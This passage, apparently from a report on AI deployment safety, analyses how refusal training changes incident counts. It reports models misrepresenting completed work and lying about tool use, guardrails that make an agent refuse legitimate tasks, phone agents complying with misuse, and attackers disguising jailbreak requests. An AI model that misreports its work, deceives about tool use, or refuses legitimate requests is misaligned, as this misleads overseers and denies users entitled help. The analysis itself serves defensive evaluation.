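Stronger refusal training stops most casual attackers but far fewer persistent ones. It still slows the persistent ones down, and some will decide that a $60 refund isn't worth the time. FAR.AI's cost estimates, described earlier, show how much the effort required differs between models.

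Some products could clearly refuse more harmful requests. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine models as phone agents, which operate a phone's apps for the user. Most of them rarely refused instructions to misuse the apps. Training such agents to refuse openly harmful requests should prevent harm, even if a determined attacker could still find a way round the refusals.

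Providers can also improve refusals considerably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. If real attackers used the same attacks in the same proportions, and nothing else changed, incidents of this kind should fall by a similar amount. OpenAI hasn't shown that they did. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, bases the claim of greater resistance on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, and gives no figures for incidents.

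### Why the total may barely change

Attackers can respond to better training by changing their methods. In Anthropic's bounty programme, for example, safety training did little to stop requests that participants had disguised. In a live product, this adaptation might appear as a low success rate just after a new model's release, followed by a gradual rise. Williams and colleagues found that rates changed while a model was in use, but the production data can't confirm that attackers' adaptation was the cause. New attacks, different users and changes to the system prompt could all have contributed.

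There is better evidence that most failures happen without an attacker. In the ChatGPT data, GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies. The rates for all 11 kinds of disallowed content, from harassment to violent wrongdoing, add up to about 312 per 100,000, even counting a reply more than once if it falls into several categories. Even if perfect refusal training had removed all of that content, it would have left the invented facts, as well as the replies that misrepresented completed work (259 per 100,000) or lied about the use of tools (207).

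These counts don't measure severity. Most invented facts probably do little damage, while one answer that helps somebody carry out an attack could do a great deal. A provider worried about catastrophic misuse may care much more about the smaller group. Invented facts matter more to a shop, which may have to pay for a false statement, as Air Canada did.

Refusal training also misses many harmful requests that look ordinary, such as a polite request for an undeserved refund. The phone agents succeeded more often at misuse that resembled everyday activity, like online fraud.

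An assistant that behaves better in conversation may not use its tools more safely. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), the safety of most models' text poorly predicted the safety of their tool calls. Checking and revising the agents' planned actions reduced the share of unsafe results from 10.6% to 7.1% without measurably reducing task completion. However, the agents completed only 34% to 38% of the tasks, so a more capable product might see a larger drop in completed tasks.

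The software around a model can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models that answered directly with the same models inside larger programs. One program, which split each task among several calls to the model and combined the answers, produced about one additional unsafe response for every 14 queries. Another, in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting, produced one for every 133. The first program made answers less truthful and more biased but did better on tests that include false refusals. These tests did not use jailbreaks, but the results are another reason for a deployer not to assume that a provider's improvement will be the same size in its own product.

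Finally, stricter training can cause incidents by making a model refuse legitimate requests. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) provides an extreme example with guardrails that review an agent's actions. When the researchers inverted the guardrail's feedback, an agent based on Gemini-3.7-Flash followed the safety rules 100% of the time but completed only 4.7% of its tasks. The trade-off was much smaller for another model given normal feedback, whose adherence to the rules rose from 76.8% to 85.1% while its task completion fell from 83.6% to 82.4%.

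Small increases in false refusals can outweigh the benefit of better training. In the example with a million conversations, better training prevents four incidents, reducing the total from 105 to 101. Suppose it also causes 500 extra false refusals, and 1% of those seriously disrupt a customer, perhaps because she can't get a safety warning or cancel an order. That adds five incidents, raising the total to 106. With only 100 extra false refusals, the total would be 102. To know whether the training helped, the company needs to count both the incidents it prevents and those caused by extra false refusals.

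### Separating refusal training from other safeguards

Providers usually strengthen several defences at once, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with better refusal training, along with classifiers, wider monitoring for misuse and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. If cyberattacks using ChatGPT fell afterwards, any of these changes could be responsible. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work than it ultimately wants, so a fall in misuse might partly reflect a fall in all security work done with the model.

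Each kind of defence mainly affects one part of the incident formula:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Banning or restricting suspicious accounts | Fewer attacks (a) |
| Refusal training | Fewer successful attacks (s) |
| Safety classifiers | Fewer successful attacks (s) |
| Narrower tool permissions | Less harm from each success (h) |

Suppose a company introduces account bans, refusal training and narrower permissions in the same month, and each halves its part of the formula. The expected number of jailbreak incidents falls from 5 to

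5 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.625,

or by 87.5%. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the whole reduction to whichever change the company chose to announce, although each one alone would have achieved 50%.

Sometimes refusal training can't be separated from other defences, even in principle. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. These extra refusals depend on both the model's training and the system that rates the accounts. If that system misses an attacker, the stricter training doesn't affect that attacker's requests.

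The value of refusal training also depends on which defences a product already has. Without a classifier, lowering the success rate from 5% to 1% prevents four of the five incidents in the example. If a classifier already stops 95% of the attacks that get past the model, the same training lowers the expected number of incidents from 0.25 to 0.05 a month, which prevents one incident every five months. It may prevent fewer if it mostly stops attacks that the classifier would have caught anyway, or more if the model and the classifier have different weaknesses.

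A provider can investigate this in its own records, which show whether the model refused, a classifier intervened or an account limit ended the attempt. A deployer can add what happened next, such as whether the refund tool paid. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse incidents when the records stay inside the company. Even the provider and deployer may each lack information that the other has. OpenAI could know that its model approved a customer's request but not that her order was 41 days old, while the kitchenware shop could know that it had lost $60 but not which of OpenAI's safeguards had failed.
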